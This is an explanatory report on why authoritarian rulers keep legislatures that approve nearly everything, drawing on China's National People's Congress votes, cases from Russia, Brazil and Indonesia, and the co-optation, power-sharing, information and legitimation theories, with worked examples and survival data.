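# Rubber-stamp legislatures: why authoritarian rulers keep bodies that approve nearly everything

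## What a rubber-stamp legislature is

A rubber-stamp legislature is one that approves nearly every proposal from the executive that controls it. Most authoritarian states have a legislature, and many of these are rubber stamps. Political scientists have spent much of the past twenty years studying what authoritarian governments gain from keeping such legislatures.

The best-known example is the National People's Congress, China's national legislature. On 11 March 2018 it voted on a package of constitutional amendments, including one that removed the two-term limit on the presidency and allowed Xi Jinping to remain head of state after 2023. *China ends presidential term limits*, in the South China Morning Post, reported 2,958 votes in favour (99.8 per cent of those cast), 2 against, 3 abstentions and one invalid ballot. China had adopted the limit in 1982, after Mao Zedong's campaigns had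 shown the dangers of one-man rule. In *Xi Jinping can now rule China for as long as he wants* (Los Angeles Times, 2018), Willy Lam, a specialist on Chinese politics, said that Xi would probably have been unhappy with much less support. Human Rights in China (2018), an advocacy group, noted that the ballot was secret. Fear of being named as a dissenter therefore cannot explain the whole result, unless deputies doubted the secrecy.

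The pattern was the same eight years later. On 12 March 2026 the congress passed a Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress by 2,756 votes to 3, with 3 abstentions. According to NPC Observer's *NPC Calendar* (2026), the law puts into statute Xi's assimilationist doctrine on ethnic minorities, which aims to strengthen a single Chinese national identity and mute the others. About 15 per cent of the deputies, well over 400 people, belong to ethnic minorities, but only six of the 2,762 deputies whom the State Council of China counted at the closing meeting did not vote for the law.

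Deputies sometimes vote no, and more do so on some matters than on others. Changhao (2026), who writes for NPC Observer, a website that follows the Chinese legislature, compiled the results of all eleven votes of that session. The Supreme People's Court's annual report drew the most dissent, with 44 votes against and 15 abstentions. The government's work report drew one vote against and two abstentions.

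There is no agreed number of refusals at which a legislature stops being a rubber stamp. NPC Observer's *FAQs* describes the label as fair for China's full National People's Congress because the congress has never voted down any item on its agenda, whether a bill, a budget, a report or a nomination. The label fits the congress's Standing Committee less well. The committee, which has about 175 members and passes most national laws between the annual sessions, once failed to pass an amendment to the Highway Law and has quietly shelved four other bills.

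In this report, "the ruler" means the person, party or junta that holds executive power in an authoritarian regime. A "deputy" is any member of a legislature, whatever the local title. An "approval body" is any person, committee, assembly or system whose consent the rules formally require before a decision takes effect. A legislature is one kind of approval body.

### How common such bodies are

Legislatures are a normal part of authoritarian government. Sudduth, in *Dictators beware! Creating nominally democratic institutions won’t prevent your overthrow*, reports that they existed in about 78 per cent of autocracy-years between 1946 and 2010. An autocracy-year is one country under authoritarian rule in one year, so a regime that lasts forty years counts forty times. *Contested or established?* (2019) reports that more than three quarters of all countries, including democracies, had a legislature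 in 1950, and more than nine tenths did in 1990. Almost every country has one today.

Having a legislature is one thing and needing its consent is another. Tavana and York (2025), in *Legislative Cooptation in Authoritarian Regimes*, take up the second point with data from Varieties of Democracy, a project that collects country experts' ratings of political institutions. Of 87 authoritarian regimes in 2020, 55 always required the legislature's approval to pass a law, 23 usually did, and 5 did not. (Four regimes are missing from this breakdown.)

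These figures show that in most authoritarian regimes someone has to ask a legislature for its consent, but not how often the legislature gives it, so they can't be used to count rubber stamps. Kuwait, for example, always requires legislative approval, and its elected deputies vote against the government's position in about a tenth of the votes they cast. *Contested or established?* also found that the powers of legislatures vary more among less democratic countries than among democratic ones.

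### How a ruler keeps control

A ruler has three levers over a legislature: who gets a seat, what comes to a vote, and what happens to deputies afterwards.

Rulers secure much of a legislature's compliance by controlling who becomes a deputy. *What do legislatures in authoritarian regimes do?* (Jensen 2012) collects short answers to that question from ten specialists. One of them, Barbara Geddes, thought a legislature especially unlikely to have influence where deputies face no competition for their seats, the dictator vets nominations and the body meets only briefly each year. In China, the Communist Party controls nominations at every level of the system of people's congresses, and the 2026 session lasted eight days. More than a third of the deputies are party or government officials, so many of them vote on reports from their own hierarchy. Geddes added that a nomination also rewards loyal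 supporters and brings substantial benefits. Deputies therefore tend to agree with the ruler already, and they could lose those benefits by opposing him.

Control of the agenda is less visible. In China's National People's Congress, a delegation or a group of 30 deputies may submit a bill, and deputies submitted an average of 465 a year between 2013 and 2022 (NPC Observer, *What Happens to the Delegate Bills Introduced During Annual NPC Sessions?*, 2024). The Presidium, a steering body of about 170 members, decides whether the full congress will consider a bill, and it follows the advice of a secretariat that screens the submissions. In 45 years the secretariat recommended only one bill, a 1993 proposal from the Guangdong delegation to create a committee to prepare for the handover of Hong Kong.

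The rest normally go to specialist committees, which ask the relevant ministries for their views and report back towards the end of the year. These bills can still lead to laws. China's consumer protection law of 1993, for example, grew out of deputies' bills from earlier years. But the deputies do not get a vote on their own text. NPC Observer gives the practical reason that only about half of the bills come with a draft law attached. A former Standing Committee official was more candid, writing that new bills could bring "uncertain and uncontrollable factors" into the session. The congress, which has never voted down an item, has therefore hardly ever voted on one that the leadership had not chosen.

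Ilya Ponomarev was the only member of the State Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, to vote against annexing Crimea in 2014. In April 2015 the Duma voted 438 to 1 to lift his immunity so that prosecutors could investigate him for embezzlement, which he denies, as Meduza reported in *Only Russian MP to vote against annexing Crimea now faces criminal prosecution* (2015). In June 2016 it voted 413 to 3 to remove him from his seat. The formal ground, according to Meduza's *The only Russian lawmaker to vote against the annexation of Crimea* (2016), was repeated absence, under a law that Russia had enacted only the month before. He had been away for about a year, and the record does not prove that he lost his seat because of his vote on Crimea, but other deputies could still conclude that dissent might be punished.

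In 1968, Brazil's military government wanted to prosecute a deputy, Marcio Moreira Alves, who had suggested in a speech that Brazilian women avoid relationships with military men until democracy returned. Scott Desposato, another specialist Jensen consulted, recounts that Congress refused to lift Alves's immunity. The next day the military began a crackdown. It removed opposition deputies from office and jailed them, and it kept Congress all but closed for several years, letting deputies back in briefly to approve a new president and a new constitution.

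### Why a near-perfect approval rate is hard to read

A legislature can pass 100 per cent of the ruler's bills and still have some power, so the approval rate is not a reliable measure of weakness. The table sets out four invented regimes in which the ruler would like to pass ten bills.

| Invented regime | Bills deputies dislike | Bills changed before the vote | Bills withheld | Approved, out of those put to the vote | Passed as first drafted | Does the ruler pay for votes? |
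|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deputies are powerless | 4 | 0 | 0 | 10 of 10 | 10 | No |
| Deputies agree with the ruler | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 of 10 | 10 | No |
| Deputies take payment | 4 | 0 | 0 | 10 of 10 | 10 | Yes |
| The ruler expects refusals | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 of 8 | 6 | No |

All four regimes have an approval rate of 100 per cent, but the deputies in the bottom row are the strongest. They stopped two bills and softened two more without voting against anything. This happens through anticipated reaction, in which a ruler who expects a refusal changes or withholds the proposal in advance, so no refusal is recorded.

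Final votes rarely fail in Kuwait's assembly. Tavana and York attribute this to the speaker, who usually avoids public embarrassment by keeping losing bills off the floor. They also warn that high conformity may reflect concessions made before the vote.

Deputies may also hold bills back because they expect a refusal from above. Chinese deputies submitted only 269 bills in 2025, the third year in a row below 300. *The Case of Dwindling NPC Delegate Bills* (Changhao, 2025) tentatively attributes the fall to new checks before submission. Officials now brief deputies on what the ministries want to hear about, and the delegations probably filter out some proposals that are politically unsuitable or of poor quality. The number of "suggestions", which need only one signature and are harder to monitor, did not fall over the same period, so it is less likely that deputies simply ran out of things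 to ask for. Deputies have some power when a ruler withholds bills for fear of them, but the ruler has the power when deputies withhold bills for fear of the ruler, and neither kind of withholding shows up in the voting record.

More than one of these explanations can apply at once. Indonesians had a saying about the deputy's job under Soeharto, who ruled until 1998, which the political scientist Thomas Pepinsky translates for Jensen as "show up, sit down, shut up, get paid". It describes deputies who were both powerless and paid. To tell powerlessness, payment, agreement and anticipation apart, a researcher needs evidence beyond the final vote count, such as early drafts, the deputies' bank accounts or company records, and minutes of meetings that nobody expected to become public.

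Democratic governments with disciplined majorities also win nearly all their votes. They do so partly because party leaders influence who may stand as a candidate, the government has a large say over the legislative timetable, and rebels may wait a long time for promotion. Tavana and York describe winning votes in an authoritarian legislature as in some ways analogous to building a coalition in a democratic one.

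The two cases differ in whether the government depends on the legislature. In a parliamentary democracy the majority usually has a direct part in choosing the government and can bring it down, so a prime minister may win every vote because the party's deputies have already had their say. In most autocracies the head of state appoints ministers with considerable discretion, and deputies cannot bring down the government by withdrawing their support. Elections also help distinguish the two, though not always sharply. Malaysia's ruling coalition held a supermajority from 1971 to 2008 and kept its deputies under strong party discipline, while opposition deputies sat in the same chamber and criticised it. Pepinsky remarked in 2012 that if the opposition ever won a majority, the chamber "would instantly become much more interesting". A 100 per cent approval rate does not show whether a legislature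 has powers that a different majority could use.

### The main explanations

Scholars once dismissed these bodies as a façade. They have since replaced that view with explanations that differ mainly over whom the ruler is worried about.

In theories of co-optation, the ruler gives potential opponents benefits or influence so that they cooperate instead of rebelling. The benefits may be rents, which are private material gains from office or from closeness to the ruler, or policy concessions, which are changes in policy or a say over it. Theories of power-sharing focus on the ruler's own allies, who want enough power to punish a ruler who breaks the bargain with them. A third account is that deputies can tell rulers what citizens want and what local officials are doing, which rulers have trouble finding out. A fourth is legitimation, which means getting people to accept a decision or a regime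 as rightful. On this account, a vote is worth holding even when everyone knows the result, because it gives the decision the form of consent.

Pepinsky doubted that any single logic applies to all modern authoritarian regimes. He pointed out that in Indonesia and Malaysia, most policy came from ministries and informal contacts with the executive, not from the legislature.

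## Theories of why rulers keep one

Gandhi, Noble and Svolik (2020), in *Legislatures and Legislative Politics without Democracy*, still counted the existence of legislatures in dictatorships among the central puzzles of their field. Theorists have built mathematical models of two of the four main explanations, co-optation and power-sharing. To build a model, a theorist has to write down what the ruler wants, who knows what and who can punish whom, so a reader can see which assumption the conclusion depends on. The model cannot show that events happened as it describes.

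### Co-optation: the price of avoiding a rebellion

In *Political Institutions under Dictatorship*, Gandhi (2008) starts from two problems that face any unelected ruler. The ruler must stop people from overthrowing him, and he needs some of them to work and invest, because a poor and disorderly country leaves him little to take. A united opposition with broad support is more dangerous than a small or divided one, and a ruler with income from abroad needs less from his own citizens. When either problem is serious, the ruler has to make concessions.

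How much the ruler gives up depends on what the opposition could get by fighting. In an illustrative case, power is worth 100 to whoever holds it. A rebellion would succeed with probability 0.3 and would reduce the rebels' payoff by 10 whether they won or lost. Rebelling is then worth 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20 to the opposition. The ruler would survive with probability 0.7, so a fight is worth 70 to him. If he concedes 20, he keeps 80, and the opposition does no worse than it would by fighting. Any concession between 20 and 30 suits both sides. This range is 10 wide because a concession avoids the loss of 10 that a rebellion would cause.

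If the rebellion has only a 10 percent chance of success, it is worth nothing to the rebels and the ruler need not concede anything. At 50 percent, it is worth 40, so the ruler can keep at most 60. The bargain also requires both sides to agree roughly on the odds. If the opposition put its chances at 50 percent and the ruler put them at 30 percent, the opposition would hold out for 40, the ruler would concede no more than 30, and they would fight.

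This arithmetic doesn't require a legislature, and the ruler could pay the 20 in cash. Gandhi answers that potential opponents often want a say over policy as well as money. To compromise on policy, both sides have to state what they want and work out an agreement, and a legislature gives them somewhere to do it. It also lets the ruler meet a demand without appearing weak. Appearing weak can be dangerous. *Concessions and Information Cascades in Autocracies* (Kishishita, Takagi and Tung, 2019) models Tocqueville's observation that a bad government is in most danger when it begins to reform. In an information cascade, people infer from others' actions that the regime is vulnerable, and each act of opposition encourages the next.

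Gandhi and Przeworski (2006) worked out how a ruler would combine policy concessions with shared rents. A ruler who needs more cooperation makes larger policy concessions and shares fewer rents, while one who faces a greater threat of rebellion gives more of both. Gandhi also predicts that legislatures should contain more parties where the opposition is stronger or the ruler needs more cooperation. Dictatorships with legislatures and parties should allow more free speech and spend less on the military. But their rulers should not last noticeably longer than other dictators, because a ruler sets up a legislature only when conditions force him to. A ruler with a strong opposition and a legislature ends up about as safe as one with a weak opposition and no legislature.

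Gandhi and Przeworski assume rather than prove that policy concessions need a legislature and parties. This is the weak step in their argument, because rulers can also make concessions through other channels, such as the informal contacts in Indonesia that Pepinsky described to Jensen.

The opposition also chooses whether to take part, which a model centred on the ruler can leave out. Courtenay Conrad, another of the specialists Jensen consulted, pointed out that powerful groups often refuse. They tend to win more valuable concessions from outside the legislature, and they suffer more repression. A ruler may therefore fill his legislature with the opponents he least needed to win over.

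Russia in 2011 seems to fit the theory better. After a fraudulent parliamentary election that December, parties that the regime had shut out of parliament organised the largest protests since the end of the Soviet Union. The Communists at first refused to accept the result, but within weeks they and two other tolerated parties took their seats. Ora John Reuter, who described the episode for Jensen, noted that the tolerated parties then received just under half of the committee chairmanships and deputy speakerships. The ruling party had enough votes to keep all of these posts. This is consistent with the regime giving the parties posts in exchange for not protesting, although parties that already held seats may have been less inclined to protest anyway.

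Gandhi holds that opponents have little reason to join a legislature unless it gives them some real decision-making power, even if only in narrow areas. This part of the theory cannot explain a legislature whose deputies change nothing. Such a legislature can offer opponents only rents, which the ruler could have given them in other ways.

The co-optation theory would look doubtful if rulers with weak oppositions and plenty of foreign income kept multiparty legislatures as often as other rulers did, if seats went mainly to people who had never posed a threat, or if parties kept mobilising against the government after taking its posts. The theory has some support on the last point. Buckles found in *Opposition Parties and Authoritarian Control* that parties mobilise less when their members receive political appointments, though these are not necessarily seats in a legislature.

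### Why a seat may be worth more than a promise

In the example above, the ruler has no reason to pay the 20 he offered once the rebels have gone home. Suppose they think he will keep his word with probability *q*. He would pay at most 30 to avoid a fight, so his best promise is worth 30*q* to them, while rebelling now is worth 20. They accept only if *q* is at least two thirds. If they trust him less than that, they will rebel, even though both sides would have preferred to avoid it.

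No court can enforce a ruler's promise to share power. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik 2016) cites Svolik's finding that about two thirds of the leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 broke official rules or established conventions. *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* (Magaloni 2008) argues that sharing power is harder than it looks in theories where the ruler hands over private payments immediately.

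Roger Myerson proposed in 2008 that an institution with no enforcement power can still help a ruler, just by letting his supporters share information with each other. Gehlbach and his co-authors give a short version of Myerson's model, in which a ruler has two supporters and faces a challenge in each of two rounds. He survives if both supporters fight for him and falls if neither does. If only one does, he survives with a probability that represents his own strength.

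In this invented example, each of the ruler's two supporters loses 8 every time he fights. If the regime lasts to the end, each supporter gains 10 and the ruler gains 15. A supporter who fights two rounds loses 16 to gain 10, so each needs a payment of 6 after the first round to make fighting worthwhile. Paying both costs the ruler 12 and leaves him 3.

Now suppose the ruler's chance of surviving with one supporter is 0.7. If he pays only one, the unpaid supporter stays home in the second round, but the paid one fights because he has not heard about the cheating. The ruler can expect 0.7 × 15 − 6 = 4.5, which is more than 3, so he cheats. The supporters expect this, so they do not fight for him even in the first round.

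If a legislature lets each supporter learn what the other received, the ruler can no longer safely cheat one of them. When one goes unpaid, the other expects to fight alone, at a cost of 8 for a 0.7 chance of winning 10, so he stays home too and the ruler falls. The ruler therefore pays both and survives.

A weaker ruler, with a 0.5 chance of surviving on one supporter, would expect only 1.5 from cheating. He pays both supporters even without a legislature, because losing either would leave him worse off. A ruler with a 0.9 chance is so strong that each supporter gains by fighting for him, whatever happens to the other, so neither can credibly threaten not to fight. In this model, only rulers of middling strength gain from having a legislature.

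On this theory, a seat could protect a deputy better than a private promise because other deputies can see whether the ruler has honoured it, the legislature meets repeatedly, and every deputy would lose something at once if he closed it. The seat is still not safe, and Gandhi notes that King Hussein closed and reopened Jordan's parliament four times. The protection also depends on deputies learning how the ruler treats their colleagues. If they meet briefly, hear prepared speeches and do not trust one another enough to talk, a seat offers little more protection than a private promise.

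### Power-sharing: telling theft from bad luck

Power-sharing theory is mainly about the ruler's supporters, the people in Myerson's model, rather than his opponents. Generals, party bosses and provincial leaders help a ruler govern because he has promised them part of the proceeds. Boix and Svolik give the fullest account in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, a working paper that preceded their 2013 article.

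In their model, a regime has good years, with income to divide, and bad years with none. Only the ruler sees the accounts, so an ally who receives nothing cannot tell whether there was no money or the ruler kept it. The allies' only punishment is to consider joining a challenger. If they never used it, the ruler would claim that every year was bad. They therefore have to threaten rebellion whenever they go unpaid, even when he is telling the truth.

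Suppose that one year in five is bad and that one rebellion in four succeeds. Even an honest ruler then has a 5 per cent chance of losing power each year and about a 40 per cent chance over ten years.

Regular meetings remove this risk. If the allies sit on a body that reviews revenue and spending, they can see for themselves that a year was bad and have no reason to rebel. They can also see when the ruler cancels a meeting or hides an account. They can still threaten to rebel, but they need to act on the threat only if the ruler has cheated. This makes the ruler's future safer, so he has more to lose by stealing.

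Boix and Svolik express the gain as a condition on the ruler's patience. Let *C* be the part of a good year's income that goes to the allies, π the probability of a good year, φ the probability that a rebellion succeeds, and δ the value that the ruler now places on one unit of next year's income. He keeps his word

- without such a body, if δ ≥ *C* / (*C* + φ(π − *C*));
- with one, if δ ≥ *C* / (*C* + φπ(1 − *C*)).

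If *C* is 0.4, π is 0.8 and φ is 0.25, the thresholds are 0.80 without the body and about 0.77 with it. A ruler who values next year's income at 78 per cent of this year's will therefore cheat without the body and keep his word with it. This range is narrow and depends on φ. As a rebellion's chance of success falls towards zero, both thresholds rise towards 1, and no ruler who prefers income now to income later will then keep the bargain, however often the allies meet.

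A challenger's chance of success depends on how power is divided. If governing takes 60 per cent of the power in a country, a ruler with 20 per cent needs allies with 40, which leaves outsiders with 40. A challenger who has all the outsiders still needs half of the allies. If the ruler has 30 per cent, the challenger needs two thirds of them. At 40 per cent the challenger needs every ally, and above that no coalition can govern without the ruler.

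Boix and Svolik use the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's top committee, to show what happens when the balance of power shifts. Until the purges of 1936–38, its members decided important matters together and generally followed its rules. By then Stalin had enough power to rule alone. The formal rules hardly changed, but the decisions moved to a small group of his choosing, which often met late at night and kept no record. Between 1950 and 1952, when Stalin was ill and often away from Moscow, this group met without him about 40 times a year, with agendas and clear rules of membership. After his death the Politburo worked as a committee again. Boix and Svolik chose this case because it fits their theory, so it illustrates the theory more than it tests it. But power shifted several times within one regime, and the way the leaders met changed with it.

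This result implies that a legislature whose members have no power of their own can't restrain the ruler, even if the agenda, the quorum and the vote all stay in place. Its deputies may hear the accounts every year and learn exactly how much the ruler has taken, but they can't act on that knowledge. A seat is useful to someone who already has soldiers, a region or a union and could turn them against the ruler, but it doesn't provide them. *Guarding the Guardians* reaches a related conclusion with a different model, in which sharing power commits a ruler because it increases the number of people willing to defend the arrangement, whatever their titles or roles.

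Theorists disagree about whether meeting can itself make people stronger. In Myerson's account, supporters who see the same breach can all abandon the ruler together, each because he expects the others to. Boix and Svolik doubt that shared expectations matter much when failure may be fatal, and think allies look instead at how power is distributed and what they get from the current ruler. On either view, members must have support to withdraw. Myerson's two supporters were the ruler's only defence, which few deputies in a rubber-stamp legislature could claim to be.

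Deputies whom the ruler can easily replace are cheap to keep loyal. Selectorate theory, which Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik also set out, distinguishes the supporters a ruler needs from the larger pool of people who could replace them. A supporter who defects to a challenger risks being replaced later by someone else from the pool, and a larger pool makes this more likely. In the simple version, the ruler keeps each supporter loyal by paying them total revenue divided by the number of people in the pool. With revenue of 100 and ten supporters from a pool of 50, each gets 2 and the ruler keeps 80. With a pool of 20, each gets 5 and he keeps 50. So if deputies are easy to replace but still receive a great deal, something else must explain the payment, such as their influence at home.

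A balance of power can also hold a ruling group together without any institution. In a model by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues that the same review describes, three leaders have power of 3, 4 and 5. The two weaker ones could combine to eliminate the strongest, but the weakest will refuse because he would be next, so all three stay. If a fourth leader with power of 10 joins them, the original three use their combined power of 12 to throw him out. The leaders only need to estimate everyone's strength correctly. Power-sharing theorists therefore have to show that secrecy is a serious problem and that the legislature is where the allies overcome it.

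The legislature may often not be the main check on an authoritarian ruler. Svolik told Jensen that the main checks on China's leaders appeared to lie in the Politburo's Standing Committee, a small group at the top of the Communist Party, rather than in the National People's Congress. He thought Chile's military junta and Iran's Council of Guardians might have played a similar role. In *Lawmaking under Authoritarianism*, Bonvecchi and Simison (2026) extend power-sharing theory to ask why some authoritarian legislatures are more powerful than others, a more promising question than why they exist.

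The power-sharing theory would be weakened if coups were equally common whether or not the ruler's allies sat in the legislature, after controlling for other differences between regimes. The theory also implies that rulers will abandon these bodies once the balance of power has shifted heavily in their favour, so it is the wrong explanation for a legislature that keeps meeting under a ruler whom nobody can remove. Boix and Svolik expect rulers with legislatures to stay in office longer, which directly contradicts Gandhi's theory, and both sides report cross-country data that support their view.

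### Information: what a ruler learns from deputies

Secrecy hurts the ruler as well as his allies. People who fear punishment praise him in public, so he cannot tell supporters from enemies. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma: repression leaves a ruler less secure because it deprives him of information about discontent. *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a version in which heavy repression also hides the ruler's popularity from his opponents. He may then deploy his police against a nonexistent threat or fail to deploy them against a real one.

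The same silence also harms policy. Svolik gave Jensen the example of the Great Leap Forward of 1958–62, when Mao forced collectivisation and backyard steel production on rural China. More than 30 million people died in the famine and repression that followed, and no one who could have stopped the policy dared to oppose it. By Svolik's account, Mao was also too powerful for anyone around him to restrain.

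A legislature might help a ruler learn what people want if deputies could complain a little without being punished. Hummel's *Mutual Restraint* describes an arrangement in which deputies keep their criticism within limits and the regime leaves low-stakes criticism alone. The deputies keep their places, and the regime learns something from what they say. Hummel finds patterns consistent with this in votes and bills from Kyrgyzstan's parliament between 2016 and 2020. Voting patterns can show that deputies held back and that the regime tolerated them, but they are weaker evidence that anyone in the government learned something.

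Rory Truex, who thinks the main purpose of China's National People's Congress is informational, told Jensen about a motion on water shortages that deputies from Ningxia, a poor region in the north-west, submitted in 2010. Several ministries considered it, and the government, probably acting on what it had learned, later spent 1.13 billion yuan on irrigation for 200,000 villagers. The deputies conveyed this information through a motion rather than a vote.

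The same limits that make criticism safe also restrict what the ruler learns from it. A deputy can report that a district lacks water but is much less likely to report that its residents want a different president, even though the ruler may need that information most.

The vote itself carries information only if the legislature treats good and bad proposals differently. If 80 per cent of a government's proposals are good, and the legislature passes 99 per cent of the good ones and 98 per cent of the bad ones, then out of 1,000 proposals it passes 792 good ones and 196 bad ones. Good proposals make up 80.2 per cent of those passed (792 of 988). Someone who knew nothing else about a proposal would therefore be only 0.2 percentage points more confident that it was good after learning that the legislature had approved it.

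The table compares that body with two others. All the figures are invented.

| Good proposals before the vote | Good ones passed | Bad ones passed | Overall approval rate | Good among those approved | Good among those refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99% | 98% | 98.8% | 80.2% | 66.7% |
| 80% | 99% | 50% | 89.2% | 88.8% | 7.4% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 10% | 98.8% | 99.9% | 24.8% |

The bodies in the top and bottom rows have the same approval rate, but the bottom one is a good filter. It stops nine out of ten bad proposals but receives few of them. Nobody could learn this from the voting record. An observer would need an independent judgement of which proposals were bad, or would have to submit deliberately bad ones and see what happened to them.

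In the top row, a refusal is more informative than an approval because it lowers confidence from 80 per cent to about 67, but only 12 proposals in 1,000 are refused. Besides the result, the ruler may learn something from the number of votes against, as when 44 Chinese deputies voted against the Supreme People's Court's report in 2026. The ruler can learn from these votes only if deputies think they can safely vote no, and publicity may make them more careful.

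The information theory would be wrong about a particular legislature if its deputies' complaints were unrelated to what their constituents wanted, or if ministries never acted differently after receiving them. The deputies' information would be redundant if the ruler already had it from other sources. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik cite a model by Peter Lorentzen in which regimes tolerate small local protests because they learn from them. A ruler who learns from such protests may gain little from a deputy's speech.

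### Legitimation: who has to accept the decision

In theories of legitimation, the ruler gains from how other people view the vote. They may come to believe the decision is rightful because a legislature consented to it. Or they may still think it is wrong but comply because it followed the correct procedure and they expect everyone else to comply. A ruler may be content with compliance, which is often all he can observe. Whether belief or compliance matters more depends on the audience.

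Citizens are the usual audience in these theories. Pepinsky thought that Indonesia's parliament under Soeharto existed to maintain what the political scientist Bill Liddle had called the "useful fiction" of democratic legitimation. The phrase does not specify who was meant to believe the fiction. Indonesians who joked that a deputy's job was to sit down and get paid seem not to have believed it, but they could still have found it easier to obey a government that kept up the appearance of democracy than one that openly ruled by force.

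A legislature's approval has a more practical use for officials and judges. A tax inspector needs a law to cite and a court needs a text to apply, and correct procedure protects both if someone later asks why they acted, even if they think the deputies are puppets. In Brazil, a retired general insisted to Scott Desposato that the military had never staged a coup in 1964. He said the president had left the country without permission and Congress had voted a general into his place. Desposato suggested that the president might have left because he feared arrest. The generals evidently valued Congress's consent, though nobody can have thought it was freely given. After closing Congress, they later reopened it just to obtain that consent.

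*Legalistic autocrats* (2025) examines whether leaders in countries that had become democracies since the 1970s are more likely to respect presidential term limits when the chambers of the legislature must vote on constitutional amendments separately rather than together. This rule can matter only if leaders who want to stay in office treat the amendment procedure as an obstacle. However, most of these legislatures are freer than a rubber stamp, and a ruler who controls every chamber need not care whether they vote separately or together.

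Rulers may also keep a parliament because foreign governments want to see one. Gandhi has a good objection to this old view of legislatures as window dressing for outsiders. If a legislature had no drawbacks and improved a ruler's reputation abroad, every dictator should have one. In the decades after the Second World War, however, the share of dictatorships with a legislature moved between 60 and 88 per cent, so some rulers saw either a drawback or no benefit. Her objection is weaker now that almost every dictatorship has a legislature. A foreign government may also know that a parliament is powerless and still accept it as a reason to keep trading with the regime or sending it aid.

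The last audience is the elite, the generals, ministers and party officials who might one day back a rival. The best models of this audience concern elections. In one group of them, which Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik review, a popular ruler holds a competitive election because the result discourages his enemies. The result is convincing because an unpopular ruler could not safely hold one. A vote in a legislature that the ruler has filled himself carries little such risk. A weak ruler could probably have obtained 99 per cent as well, so 99 per cent does not prove that he is strong. But if the vote suddenly fell to 80 per cent, every member of the elite would learn at the same moment that others were willing to defect. On this reasoning a ruler gains little from each successful vote but could be badly damaged by a poor one, so he might reasonably prefer not to hold it. The fact that he still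 does suggests that he expects some benefit from another audience, or that cancelling a customary vote would itself look like weakness.

Each version of the theory could be wrong even if the others are right. If citizens accept a decision just as readily when they hear that no legislature has voted on it, the vote does not persuade them. If officials carry out decrees as promptly as laws, and courts enforce both, the legal form adds nothing. The version about foreign governments requires them to treat regimes with and without parliaments differently, and the version about elites requires their members to change their plans after a vote. Obedience alone cannot show whether people believe in a decision or merely comply with it, because both groups pay their taxes. Researchers have to ask people in a way that makes an honest answer safe, or watch what they do when they think nobody will punish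 them.

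## What comparisons across countries show

Boix and Svolik expect rulers with legislatures to last longer than others, while Gandhi does not. Comparing how long the two groups stayed in power should be easy. It is harder to tell whether legislatures caused any difference, because rulers decide for themselves whether to have one, and those who want one may differ from the rest in other ways.

### Rulers' time in power

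Gandhi and Przeworski (2007), in *Authoritarian Institutions and the Survival of Autocrats*, studied the authoritarian rulers of 139 countries between 1946 and 1996. They estimated how many parties each ruler needed, given his opposition and his need for cooperation, then checked whether rulers with fewer lost power sooner.

The categories depended more on parties than on legislatures. A year of authoritarian rule went into the bottom category if the regime had no parties, or had several but no legislature. It went into the middle category if there was a single party, and into the top one if the legislature contained more than one independent party. A regime with a legislature but no parties was therefore placed in the bottom category, while 183 of the 3,518 country-years reached the middle category without any legislature.

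Their model predicted the category from the ruler's circumstances. Civilian rulers had legislatures in 92.5 per cent of their years in power, against about 60 per cent for both monarchs and military rulers. Gandhi and Przeworski reason that a king already has a court and a general has an army, whereas a civilian has to build an organisation to govern with. Rulers who relied on mineral exports had fewer parties, while those who had inherited parties from a predecessor, or who ruled when more of the world was democratic, had more. The model put 63 per cent of country-years in the right category. Always guessing the most common category would have been right 37 per cent of the time, so rulers' choices follow a pattern to some extent.

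The table gives the average years in power for the 354 rulers who had lost office and survived it, with the number of rulers in parentheses.

| Parties the ruler had | Predicted to need none | Predicted to need one | Predicted to need several |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 (47) | 3.6 (57) | 1.9 (22) |
| One | 10.1 (59) | 9.1 (32) | not given (1) |
| Several | 10.1 (16) | 8.8 (91) | 5.3 (29) |

The 79 rulers who had fewer parties than the model predicted lasted 3.3 years on average, and the others lasted 8.4. The gap of 5.1 years has a standard error of 0.64, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. This also partly reconciles the two theories, because rulers who match their institutions to the threat might all last about equally long, as Gandhi expects, while those who misjudge it would still fall early.

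Part of the gap comes from how the groups are defined. A ruler who needs no parties cannot have too few, so the short-lived group contains only rulers in harder positions. Comparing rulers predicted to need the same number of parties removes this problem, and most of the gap remains. Among rulers predicted to need one party, those with none lasted 3.6 years and those with one or more lasted about 8.9 years.

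The first column fits the theory less well. These rulers supposedly needed no parties, yet those who had them lasted almost four years longer. Gandhi and Przeworski suggest that such rulers wanted cooperation or were cautious. A simpler explanation is that founding a party and filling a legislature takes a while, and a ruler who falls in his second year may not have had time to do either. Early falls would then be concentrated in the top row even if parties did not help rulers stay in power, and averages of completed reigns cannot rule this out.

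Rulers with the right number of parties did not all last equally long. Those with one party lasted 9.1 years, compared with 6.3 and 5.3 for the other two matched groups. Communism does not explain the difference, since non-communist one-party rulers lasted just as long. Gandhi and Przeworski point out that single parties absorb trade unions, youth groups and even stamp collectors' associations, but they do not settle why one-party rulers last longer. If this absorption is the reason, these rulers last longer mainly because of the party, and the legislature may only be where it meets.

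Ezrow and Frantz (2011) find a similar pattern for whole regimes. In *State Institutions and the Survival of Dictatorships*, they report that dictatorships with parties and legislatures last longer than those without them and cope better when one leader replaces another.

### Growth and investment

If a ruler can seize any factory he likes, people will stop building factories, so he might gain from a legislature that can stop him. Wright (2008), in *Do Authoritarian Institutions Constrain?*, calls such a legislature "binding" and argues that rulers create one when they depend on domestic investment. Rulers who depend on natural resources don't need investors' trust, and they use a nonbinding legislature to bribe and divide the opposition when they face a serious challenge.

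Wright studied 121 authoritarian regimes from 1950 to 2002 and found that binding legislatures were associated with higher economic growth and more domestic investment, while nonbinding ones were associated with lower growth. Rubber stamps fall in the second group almost by definition. But Wright's own theory gives a reason to doubt that the legislature causes the slower growth. If rulers set up nonbinding legislatures when they have resource money and dangerous opponents, either of those could slow growth on its own.

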